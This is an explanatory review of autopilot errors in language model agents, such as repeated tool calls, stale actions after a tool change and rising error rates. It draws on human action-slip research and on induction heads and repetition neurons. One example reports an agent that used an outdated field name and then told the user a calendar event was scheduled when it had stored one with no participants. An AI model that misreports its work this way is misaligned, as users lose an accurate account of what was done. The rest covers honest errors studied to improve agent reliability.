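# Repetitive action sequences and autopilot errors in language model agents

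## Agents, transcripts and what counts as an autopilot error

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through tools, one step at a time. The model reads a request, picks a tool (a search, a database write, a shell command), reads the result, and picks again. The program adds each step to the text the model reads before the next one, so the agent's own past steps make up a growing share of its input. After a long run of similar steps, an agent sometimes takes another similar step when the situation calls for something else. People do this too, and psychologists call it an action slip. It is hard to tell how much the run of similar steps contributes to an agent's error, because several other causes would produce the same log.

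### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 50 customers from the "basic" plan to the "standard" plan, except any who have a contract hold. The agent has one tool that reads a customer's record and another that updates it. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the request and the tool definitions, which briefly describe each tool's name and arguments. The model outputs a call to read record 1. The harness runs the call and gets an observation, in this case a record showing the basic plan and no hold. It appends the call and the observation to the transcript, the running log of everything so far, and sends the whole transcript back to the model. The model then outputs a call that sets customer 1 to "standard", the database returns "ok", the harness appends that pair as well, and the job moves on to customer 2.

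Commercial agents work much like this. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent: the model either requests a tool call, in which case the harness runs it, appends the output and queries the model again, or it writes a message to the user and the turn ends. The old input is an exact prefix of the new one. That is partly a matter of money, since the provider can then reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the rule in one line:

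$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the model's input at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the observation, and $\oplus$ means "append". The action goes into the input word for word, whether or not it worked.

If none of the first 37 customers had a hold, the transcript contains 74 calls by the time the agent reaches customer 38, and they differ in little except the customer number. The sentence about contract holds appears only once, at the top. These proportions are realistic. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that a typical task for the agent Manus takes around 50 tool calls, and that the model reads about 100 tokens (word fragments) for each one it writes. Longer jobs can overrun the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. Codex handles this with context compression, which replaces the input with a shorter substitute once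 the text passes a threshold, but this causes other problems.

### A transcript as a set of examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without retraining, which is called in-context learning. If the input contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will probably translate the fourth word into French, even without being asked to. Interpretability researchers attribute part of this ability to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Developers routinely use in-context learning by putting a few worked examples before a request, which is called few-shot prompting.

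A transcript can act as a set of examples that nobody chose. The first 37 customers fit the rules "update everyone unless there is a hold" and "update everyone" equally well. Only the instruction at the top distinguishes the two rules, and the 37 cases where it made no difference can weigh against it.

Ji reports from practice that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it "often falls into a rhythm", repeating similar actions because its context contains them. This is an engineer's diagnosis without measurements, and it could be wrong about the cause. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) make much the same claim in a research paper, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They argue that models imitate their own earlier replies as if these were few-shot examples, a tendency they call conversational inertia.

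Repeating earlier actions can be useful. An agent that has written 37 correct updates can reuse the format of the call instead of working it out again. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools whose documentation left out what a number meant, such as which end of a priority scale was the highest. Agents new to the tool succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 100% for agents that had already completed one similar task in which the request explained the meaning.

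### When repetition is an error

Most repetition in an agent's log is harmless. An agent may repeat steps because it is working through a list, asking a server every minute whether an export has finished, or retrying a call after waiting out a rate limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever, and had to build a filter to exclude harmless ones, such as code that fetches search results page by page. They describe loops in agent software as "common and often legitimate". Even when repetition looks aimless, the agent can still complete its task. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks and still succeeded in 14 of those 44.

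An autopilot error is a wrong step that continues the pattern of earlier steps when the available evidence calls for a different step. For example, customer 38's record comes back with "contract hold: yes", and the agent sets the plan to "standard" anyway. A grounded step follows from the current request, tool definition and observations, and here it would have left the record unchanged. If the database had not shown the hold, the same update would still be wrong, but it would not be an autopilot error, because the agent would have had no evidence against it.

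"Available" is imprecise in that definition. A flag in the latest observation clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a fact does if the agent would have needed one more call to find it. It seems fair to count such a fact when the agent has a tool for the check and some reason to use it, though a stricter reader could disagree.

The definition also describes only what a reader can see in the log. The reader can see that the step continues the pattern, but can't determine from any log whether the pattern caused the step.

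### Three forms

The easiest form to spot is **repeating an action with no new result**. For example, an agent reads record 12, gets the record, and reads record 12 again. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that when a tool call fails or returns an empty result, Gemini-3-Flash often makes the identical call at the next step, despite having received the failure message.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop precisely enough for a program to find it. Each step has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, where $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step $t$ is a repeat if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$, so a repeated call that returns something new does not count. The rule is useful because it needs no judgement, but it will flag some sensible polling, because two status checks that both return "pending" have the same signature.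 *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a looser category, "Duplicate Step", for highly similar calls without any substantive change of state, and treats weak progress as the main signal. Under either definition, a loop is a symptom, and whether it is also an autopilot error depends on what the agent should have done at that point.

The second form, **carrying an old action into a changed situation**, need not involve a repeated call. In the Customer 38 example, every update names a different customer, so a detector that looks for exact repeats would find nothing. The tool can also change. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that had scheduled a calendar event with the participants listed in a field named "attendees". The service then renamed the field to "guests". For the next event, the agent received a tool definition that listed "guests" but still wrote "attendees",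 and it told the user that the event was scheduled. The service had accepted the call and stored an event with no participants.

**Making more errors after earlier errors** is different in kind because it is a rise in the agent's error rate, not a particular mistake. If the agent enters the wrong plan for customers 9 and 11 and then makes mistakes more often for the rest of the job, we can't identify any single later mistake as one that the earlier ones caused. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They hypothesize that it comes from training, in which models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After error-prone work, more errors may be the more likely continuation. The agent would then be continuing a general pattern of making mistakes, so the new errors need not resemble the old ones. This stretches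 the word "autopilot" somewhat, but the suspected cause is the same.

### Rival explanations

Models get worse as their input grows, whatever it contains. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separates finding the relevant facts in a long text from solving the problem with them. On one task, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its retrieval score fell by only 8%. Input length is therefore a rival explanation for all three forms. It is especially hard to rule out for rising error rates, because the late steps, where most of the errors occur, also have the longest input. It could also explain what happened with customer 38, if the sentence about holds has less effect on the model 74 calls later.

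**Lost information.** An agent may repeat a call because it no longer has a record of making it. Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from an agent's runs after compression, each ending just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This goes against the simplest pattern explanation, in which seeing a call makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Lost information is probably the strongest rival explanation for loops, and it can also explain the other forms of error. If compression drops the sentence about contract holds, updating customer 38 is reasonable given what remains. If it garbles a rule about which plan applies, the agent will keep making errors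 from then on.

**Lack of ability.** The agent may never have understood what a contract hold was, and would have made the same mistake at customer 1. An agent that keeps repeating a failing call may not know an alternative, and one that writes an old field name may have learned it in training. If an agent handles each customer correctly 99% of the time and its steps don't influence each other, it completes all 50 without a mistake with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Roughly four runs in ten would therefore contain an error even without self-conditioning. A cluster of errors is also weak evidence of self-conditioning, because a single misreading of the request at the start can cause errors at customers 9, 11 and 40, so that the early errors predict the later ones without causing them.

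An apparent autopilot error may come from a bug in the harness rather than from the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from spring 2026. The company changed its coding agent to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the agent do this on every later turn as well, so Claude kept calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen them. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and an outsider reading those logs could easily have blamed the model.

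Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 failures of another sort, in 47 projects, where the code put no effective limit on a loop. In one of these projects, an assistant published by NVIDIA, the harness responds to an empty model output by appending a request for a real one and calling the model again, with no cap on the number of attempts. The missing cap explains why such a run might never end, but not why the model would keep returning empty output. A bug can also produce what looks like the second form, if the harness keeps sending an outdated tool definition, or the third, if it cuts off part of every observation.

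### Changing only the history

An experiment can separate these explanations by holding the current task fixed and changing only the history. The experimenter stops the job at customer 38 and leaves the request, the tool definitions and the latest observation, including its hold flag, unchanged. The experimenter then places different histories before that point and records the agent's next action many times for each one, because the same input can produce different outputs.

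| History before customer 38 | If the agent now respects the hold |
|---|---|
| None: customer 38 comes first | The agent is able to do the step |
| Unrelated text, as long as the 37 updates | Length alone did not cause the error |
| The full transcript, where the agent had a summary | The summary had dropped something it needed |
| 37 customers with a mixture of plan changes and address corrections | The uniform run of updates contributed |

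The mixture in the last row should leave out any earlier customer with a hold. A skipped customer would break up the run but also remind the agent of the rule, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two effects apart. Harness bugs have no row because no edit to the history rules them out. The experimenter has to check for them in the exact text that the model received.

Published experiments achieve this separation to different degrees. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, give an example from ordinary chat. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the input, but when the reply was included, it carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. The request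 was the same both times, which rules out lack of ability. But removing a reply also shortens the input, so length remains a possible explanation. Length is also a possible explanation in Wan and colleagues' comparison of a long and a short history leading to the same state.

Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the history without shortening it. They insert earlier answers with a chosen share of errors and compare accuracy at the same later turn. They attribute any drop after an error-free history to length, and any further drop as the share of errors rises to the errors themselves. Nearly all their models were close to perfect on the first step, so inability is a poor explanation too. Gumaan keeps the system prompt, the goal and the earlier successful steps identical byte for byte and varies only how a failed call appears in the transcript. This comparison is about as tightly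 controlled as it could be, but the models have at most 1.7 billion parameters and the results may not carry over to large ones.

Xu and colleagues compare two groups of agents that face the same final task with the same tool definition. The groups differ only in whether their earlier task ran on the current version of the tool or on another one. A third group has no earlier task. The agents in the first two groups do the earlier task themselves. When the researchers instead wrote it by hand and included a read-back, a query that checks what a write stored, the agents copied this check along with the call. Their success rate after the tool changed was 88%, compared with 46% for agents working from their own history.

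## Action slips in people

People also carry old routines into changed situations. In 1890 William James described absent-minded people who went to the bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another, and ended up in bed. Psychologists call this an action slip, in which a person means to do one thing and does another. They distinguish slips from mistakes, in which a person does what they intended but the plan was wrong.

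### Norman's theory

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) built a theory of slips from roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. Its basic unit is the schema, an organized piece of knowledge that can direct a person's movements. A parent schema corresponds to the whole intention, such as driving home, and child schemas handle the parts, such as braking and turning at the right corners. In a well-practised activity, the person only has to start the parent schema, and the rest largely runs by itself except at a few critical choice points.

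When the person forms the intention, the parent schema activates its children. Activation makes a child schema ready but doesn't start it. Each child has trigger conditions, such as the sight of a particular junction, and produces an action when the situation matches them well enough. A very active schema can start on a poor match, and a weakly active one can fail to start when it should. Norman gives no equation for this trade-off, but his explanation of slips depends mostly on it.

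His own example is a drive to the fish store. The route is almost the same as his route home, so he needs only one extra schema, for the place where the two routes split. If that schema has lost its activation when he gets there, he continues on his usual route and ends up "home, fishless".

Norman sorts slips by the stage at which something goes wrong:

- **Forming the intention.** The person misreads the situation or specifies the act too loosely. Someone types text into an editor that is waiting for commands, or puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening.
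- **Activating schemas.** An unwanted schema becomes active, or a wanted one fades. One of Norman's informants stood looking into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there.
- **Triggering schemas.** An active schema starts at the wrong moment or never starts. A runner who was counting his steps planned to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead of him. She said it first, and he replied "Thirty-three".

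Capture errors belong to the activation group. They occur when a sequence that the person performs more often or knows better takes over from a similar one that they intended. Norman summarizes this as "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." Recent use matters as well as long practice. One person who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King".

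The update to customer 38 resembles a capture error, since the intended sequence and the familiar one both begin with reading the record and differ only once the hold flag appears. Norman classifies repeated steps under loss of activation instead, citing a man who started to pour a second kettle of water into a full teapot because he had no recollection of making the tea. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise repeated a call far more often when the record of it was missing. Forgetting is a better human comparison than capture for loops of that kind.

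Norman's evidence is a collection of anecdotes that somebody noticed and wrote down. He declines to give percentages for that reason, and he admits that many slips fit more than one category. The collection can show that capture errors happen, but not how common they are or what makes them more likely.

### Two levels of control

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) adds an account of how people override habits. At the lower level, called contention scheduling, active schemas that need the same hand or mental resource inhibit one another, and one gains control when its activation passes a threshold. This process is fast and needs no deliberate attention.

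The higher level is a supervisory attentional system. Norman and Shallice think people need it when they plan, when something has gone wrong, when the task is new, when an error would be dangerous, and when they have to resist a strong habit. It affects actions only indirectly, by raising the activation of some schemas and lowering that of others, and the schemas then compete as before. If attention lapses for a moment, the extra activation disappears and the habit can win. One of the two researchers had decided to eat no more of a rich dessert, but after a brief lapse of attention "the cake got eaten".

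Norman and Shallice find some support for their account in patients with damage to the frontal lobes. In a card-sorting test where the rule changes partway through, these patients tend to keep using the old rule even after the examiner tells them it is wrong. They can also be unusually distractible. Norman and Shallice attribute both problems to a loss of supervision. Without it, a dominant schema is hard to stop, and when several schemas are equally active, control shifts between them.

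### Missed checks or lost context

James Reason, another psychologist of error, emphasized the timing of attention. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, says that about 40% of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which a complete sequence from a different, familiar activity replaces the intended one. On his account, people need to attend to the task at certain choice points, and if they are worried or distracted, they miss the check and continue with the habit. A badly timed check can also cause a slip, because someone who stops mid-routine to work out which step they are on may get it wrong, and then repeat a step or leave one out.

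Reason calls change of any kind "a powerful error producer", because without a change the habit would have been correct. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The bus struck a low railway bridge and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it was "not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus".

In 2005, two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used the task of making instant coffee to test the idea that slips come from missed checks against a rival explanation. Suppose someone has just added cream. This is a choice point, because the next step depends on whether the sugar is already in. If slips come from missed checks, an interruption should cause the most slips just before that point. The rival explanation came from a neural network that had learned to make coffee. The network's information about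 the sugar was weakest halfway through adding the cream, when it didn't affect the next movement. An interruption there should therefore cause more slips, though they would appear only later.

Twenty-two students made 50 cups per session, and four of them came back for a second session. They varied the order of cream and sugar. On 80% of the cups, an experimenter called "Freeze!" and the student solved a subtraction problem before going on. The interruption came just after the student poured in an ingredient or just as they finished stirring it. The researchers counted wrong moves at the next choice point, such as reaching for sugar a second time, including reaches that the student broke off.

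| Interruption | Cups | Cups with an error at the next choice point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 0 |
| Midway through an ingredient | 492 | 19 |
| At the end of an ingredient | 471 | 4 |

The result suggests that the errors began with lost context rather than missed checks, although a check could still catch an error before it did any harm. The result is based on only 23 errors, and an interruption may do more than distract. The experiment also provides little evidence about capture, since the students had been told to avoid a fixed order and had no dominant routine. It does show that people can lose a fact during the steps where they don't need it. The agent may lose the sentence about contract holds in a similar way, since it doesn't need that sentence while it processes 37 customers without a hold.

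### Patterns learned within minutes

People develop a habit like driving home over years, while an agent's transcript may be only an hour old. Experiments in which people pick up a pattern during the session are therefore a closer comparison.

Abraham Luchins published the best-known one in 1942. A person has three jars, A, B and C, which hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and has to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, and keep the rest:

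$$B - A - 2C = 127 - 21 - 6 = 100$$

The next several problems have the same solution. The one after them has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old formula still works, but $A - C$ is much simpler. Most people who had done the earlier problems kept using the long method, while people who started with this problem nearly always found the short one. Psychologists use the term "mental set" for this readiness to keep using a method that has been working.

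The long method isn't an error there, since it gives the right amount. A later problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, is a better test. The formula now gives 42, and only $A - C$ works. Many people with the earlier practice got stuck on this problem, although it is easy for anyone without that practice. Luchins in effect changed only the history, as an experimenter could do with customer 38.

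Reason describes a party trick with a similar structure. Someone asks you a series of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then asks what you call the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk". Reason points out that the rhymes are only part of the cause, because "yolk" is also strongly associated with "egg" and the question, unusually, contains its own answer.

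Repetition can produce errors even in a task that requires almost no thought. In *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, 26 people saw a stream of digits or faces and had to press a button for most of them but hold back for a particular one. They missed only 2 to 3% of the required presses, but pressed about a third of the times they should have held back.

People may be more likely to make errors just after an item that fits both the old rule and the new one. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes a healthy 70-year-old lawyer who first listed words beginning with "p" and then had to list animals. After about 30 seconds she named an animal that began with "p", and went back to listing "p" words that were not animals. The researchers then gave 101 people lists of digits and letters to repeat under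 a series of changing rules. Some lists had the same answer under the current rule and the previous one. For example, 2-8-8-2 is the same forwards and backwards. People made more errors on the list straight after one of these than on ordinary lists, though the difference was clear in only one of the three tasks. They did not necessarily go back to the old rule, so the lists that fit both rules may have caused a more general confusion.

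In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for autopilot in real work. They had three students label 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment, such as positive, negative or neutral. Runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the rise was consistent for two of the three students. Agreement between the students fell over the same period, from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

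This is weak evidence, partly because there were only three annotators. If labels arrive in random order, the average run length is about $1/(1-\sum p_i^2)$, where $p_i$ is the share of each label. The finished dataset was about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives 1.6. The late runs are only a little longer, and a batch with more tweets of one kind would produce them even if the annotators were paying attention. Scheduling could also have caused the falling agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Labels in the later batches were much more spread out in time. Working faster did not predict disagreement.

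### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers use a method called pointing and calling to prevent slips. The worker looks at a signal or gauge, points at it with an outstretched arm, says its name or status aloud, and only then acts. The practice developed on the railways and spread to other Japanese industries.

Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*, tested pointing and calling in a button-pressing task. According to *京大病院医療安全情報77* (2015), a Kyoto University Hospital staff safety bulletin, each person pressed the button that matched a prompt on a screen, 100 times in each of four conditions: with pointing, with calling, with both, and with neither. Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* gives figures for what is apparently the same experiment. People made 2.38 errors per 100 actions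 with neither and 0.38 with both, a reduction of about 84%. Pointing or calling alone also reduced errors, but by less. In a second experiment by Haga and colleagues, a misleading visual signal prompted people to respond wrongly, which is closer to a capture error than a mistake in the plain button-pressing task. Pointing and calling reduced those errors too.

The reason pointing and calling works is less certain. It slows people down, which could explain much of the gain. In *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) asked 20 people to judge pairs of digits by one of three rules, with a cue before each pair showing which rule applied. When the rule kept switching, people responded faster, but no more accurately, if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. Only 2.5% of all responses were errors, so accuracy had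 little room to improve. Shinohara and colleagues think the method helps people bring the right rule to mind.

People can look at the right place and still miss a change there. Haga (2007) tracked people's eyes and found that pointing brought their gaze to the target more reliably and kept it there for longer. On the last trial, he made a small change to the figure on the screen. Three of the ten people who pointed noticed it, compared with two of the ten who did not point. People could do the task correctly without looking closely, so they may have had no reason to examine the figure.

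The benefit also depends on the job. Sato and Bowler found only a small effect of pointing and calling in a driving experiment (*Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*). Shinohara and colleagues warn that if workers have to do it for every signal in a long series, the extra time and fatigue may lead to errors.

### When the check becomes part of the routine

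A person doing a second check may not pay full attention, which would weaken the check as a safeguard. Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, tested this at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Students searched 12 screens of Japanese characters for four target characters and clicked on each one they found. Some screens contained no targets. One group searched once. In the other groups, either the same person or a second person searched again, with the marks from the first search either still visible or removed. The analysis covered 183 students.

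People missed fewer targets with every form of double check than with a single check. But those who rechecked their own work with their marks still visible went through it faster than people doing a single check, and missed more targets than those whose marks had been removed. With the marks removed, one person checking twice did about as well as two people. Masuda and colleagues suggest that seeing their first answers made people more confident, though they could not rule out that the red marks drew attention away from everything else. They also describe an earlier experiment in which three or more people checking the same envelopes caught fewer errors than two did, perhaps because each relied on the others.

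People often leave out checks at work. Berman and Dismukes (2010) recorded 899 deviations from procedure on 60 airline flights, 391 of them in monitoring and 194 in the use of checklists. At one airline, the first officer had to set the pressurization system by hand after starting the engines on a few of its Boeing 737s. On one flight the first officer left this out, perhaps reverting to the procedure for the more common aircraft, and the crew did not notice the wrong setting. Matsushita and Kobayashi, in *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, found that 27 nurses in a simulated injection round carried out only 20–70% of the required safety checks, and fewer still when they had several things to deal with at once.

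Masuda's experiment suggests that a check works better when the checker can't see the earlier answer. None of the evidence here proves that checks get worse with repetition. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same people over weeks or months.

### What carries over to agents

Much of the comparison between people and models is only descriptive. An agent can update customer 38 in a way that looks like a capture error without having schemas, activation values or a supervisory system. "Attention" in a language model is a mathematical operation that weights parts of the input, and it has little in common with human attention. People also get tired and bored and forget what they did a minute ago, while an agent still has its earlier steps in the transcript unless the harness has shortened it.

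Practice also differs between people and agents. It changes a person's memory and skills. An agent's "practice" consists of what it learned in training, which resembles Norman's long-standing habits, and what is in its transcript, which resembles Luchins's water jar problems.

Given those limits, the research on people suggests three predictions to test on agents. An agent's behavior could match any of them for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

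1. **Errors cluster where a familiar sequence and the present task diverge.** The button-pressing experiment shows this pattern in people. For the plan-change job, it means more errors at customers with a hold than at the others. That alone would prove little, because continuing the pattern can only be wrong where the pattern no longer fits. An experimenter would also have to vary the history.

2. **More practice makes a change more costly.** An agent should handle the hold worse after 37 uniform updates than after five, even when the input is equally long. Practice should still help where nothing changes, and in the coffee experiment 17 of the 23 errors came in the first half of the session. The human evidence for this prediction is mixed. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* compared people's scores on a laboratory test of slips with how they coped when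 researchers switched the covers on their keys. The laboratory scores did not predict the time, effort and mistakes that the switch caused, so a result from a short, artificial task may not transfer to everyday habits. For agents, the most direct test is to change a tool after the agent has used it successfully.

3. **A check at the point of divergence helps.** For customer 38, that point comes after the agent has read the record and before it writes the new plan. The check should make the agent look at the hold flag again, without relying on its earlier conclusion that the customer is eligible. A fixed line such as "I have checked for holds" before every update could easily become one more part of the pattern, and the agent could produce it without using the flag at all.

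## How language models come to repeat text

Researchers can examine a language model more closely than a person because they can record every calculation it makes, switch off one part and run the same text again. Most of their work on repetition concerns ordinary text without tools, but an agent generates tool calls the same way it generates other text.

### Tokens and attention

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token, or word fragment, that could come next, and a program picks one. The program can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling and sometimes produces less probable tokens.

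Inside the model, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that initially describes the token there. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. In a typical layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a feed-forward network, made up of thousands of simple units called neurons, processes each position separately.

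An attention head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at each position $j$ up to $i$, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values using those weights. Leaving out a scaling constant:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

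The head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies.

### The induction circuit

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The natural prediction for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

The first, a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Each position then carries two facts:

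| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" |
| 5 | B | "comes after A" |

The second, an induction head, sits in a later layer and uses the right-hand column as its keys. At position 5 the current token is B, so the query matches the key "comes after B", which only position 3 has. The head attends to position 3 and copies C, which raises the probability that the model writes C next.

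*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the circuit on the same sequence and points out that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean, so it should work as well on database calls as on English. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that these two heads are enough to produce the behavior in a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

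In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this circuit does more than copy strings. They suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models, and that the heads also work with approximate matches, so if something like A came before something like B, then A makes B more likely. Some of the same researchers at Anthropic had already found the circuit in two-layer models.

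The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, the measure jumped early, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that each key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models improved on this measure too.

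The shared timing could still have another cause. Perhaps this is when a model first learns to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. Switching heads off, known as ablation, is a better test. In small models with only attention, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, and they grade their evidence accordingly:

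| Models | Induction heads contribute | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward networks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Later work suggests that induction heads don't act alone even in small models. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from small open models made them worse at completing a copied sequence, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the network.

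Olsson and colleagues also found what looks like a very small capture error. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the word "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once a model had developed induction heads, it became worse at predicting that first "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again. That prediction was reasonable given the earlier text, and nothing there indicated otherwise, so this doesn't qualify as an autopilot error.

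Some induction heads can continue a pattern as well as copy exact text. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model a list with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pairing, often skipping lines that shared a word but had the wrong pairing. The same head also copied random sequences. This evidence comes from one head on one kind of puzzle.

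*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some induction heads copy single tokens, while others copy whole words and take part in tasks like translating a word. With the token-copying heads switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model may therefore still be copying even when the wording changes.

### Repetition that feeds itself

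A circuit that copies whatever came next last time can reinforce its own repetition. Once the model copies a sentence, the text contains two examples of it, which makes a third copy more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, the model would start an article about a lunar crater and then write the same sentence about the crater's location over and over. In the human-written articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

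The researchers took a sentence, put $n$ copies of it in front, and compared each token's probability with its probability when the sentence stood alone. For "I love oranges", they compared the chance of "oranges" after "I love" with its chance after "I love oranges. I love". Their main measure was the share of tokens that became more probable:

$$\mathrm{IP}_n = \text{share of tokens } x_l \text{ with } P(x_l \mid n \text{ copies},\, x_{<l}) > P(x_l \mid x_{<l})$$

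Here $x_{<l}$ means the earlier tokens of the same sentence. The experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated up to 100 times. After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens in each set had become more probable. The average probability rose with further copies and then leveled off.

The length of the preceding text is unlikely to explain this result, because a string of random tokens is unpredictable however much text comes before it, unless the model has already seen that string. The effect also occurs with random strings, so it doesn't depend on meaning, which is consistent with the induction circuit.

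The probability of repeating a sentence rose faster and reached a higher level when the sentence was more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding picks probable tokens, so a model's own output is especially prone to loops. Once the model writes a likely sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it, and each repeat makes another more likely.

Most of these probabilities are about how a repeat continues once it has begun. In the oranges example, "I love" is already in the model's context. The experiment provides less evidence about why a model starts repeating a sentence instead of starting a new one.

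### Repetition neurons

Attention heads are not the only parts involved. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 texts that had fallen into a loop from each of four models. For every neuron $n$, they averaged its activity over the 30 tokens before the loop began ($a_n$) and the 30 tokens after ($\bar{a}_n$), and took the difference:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

A few neurons had very large differences, and their activity kept growing as the loop went on. Most were in the last layer, with a second cluster around the middle of the model.

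Hiraoka and Inui then switched these neurons off at the point where a text had started to loop. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most of the repetition remains unexplained. Boosting the neurons in texts that had not looped produced new loops. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence normally before copying earlier ones. But boosting random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

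If neurons and heads like these cause loops, removing them might look like a cure. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured what it would cost. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to sort short sequences into those with a pattern, such as "XHXH", and those without, such as "ZEWF". The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to work out the task from ten examples. The table shows how far its recall fell, meaning the share of patterned sequences that it labeled correctly:

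| Switched off | Fall in recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the late layers | about 40–68 |
| The top 3% of induction heads | about 50–77 |
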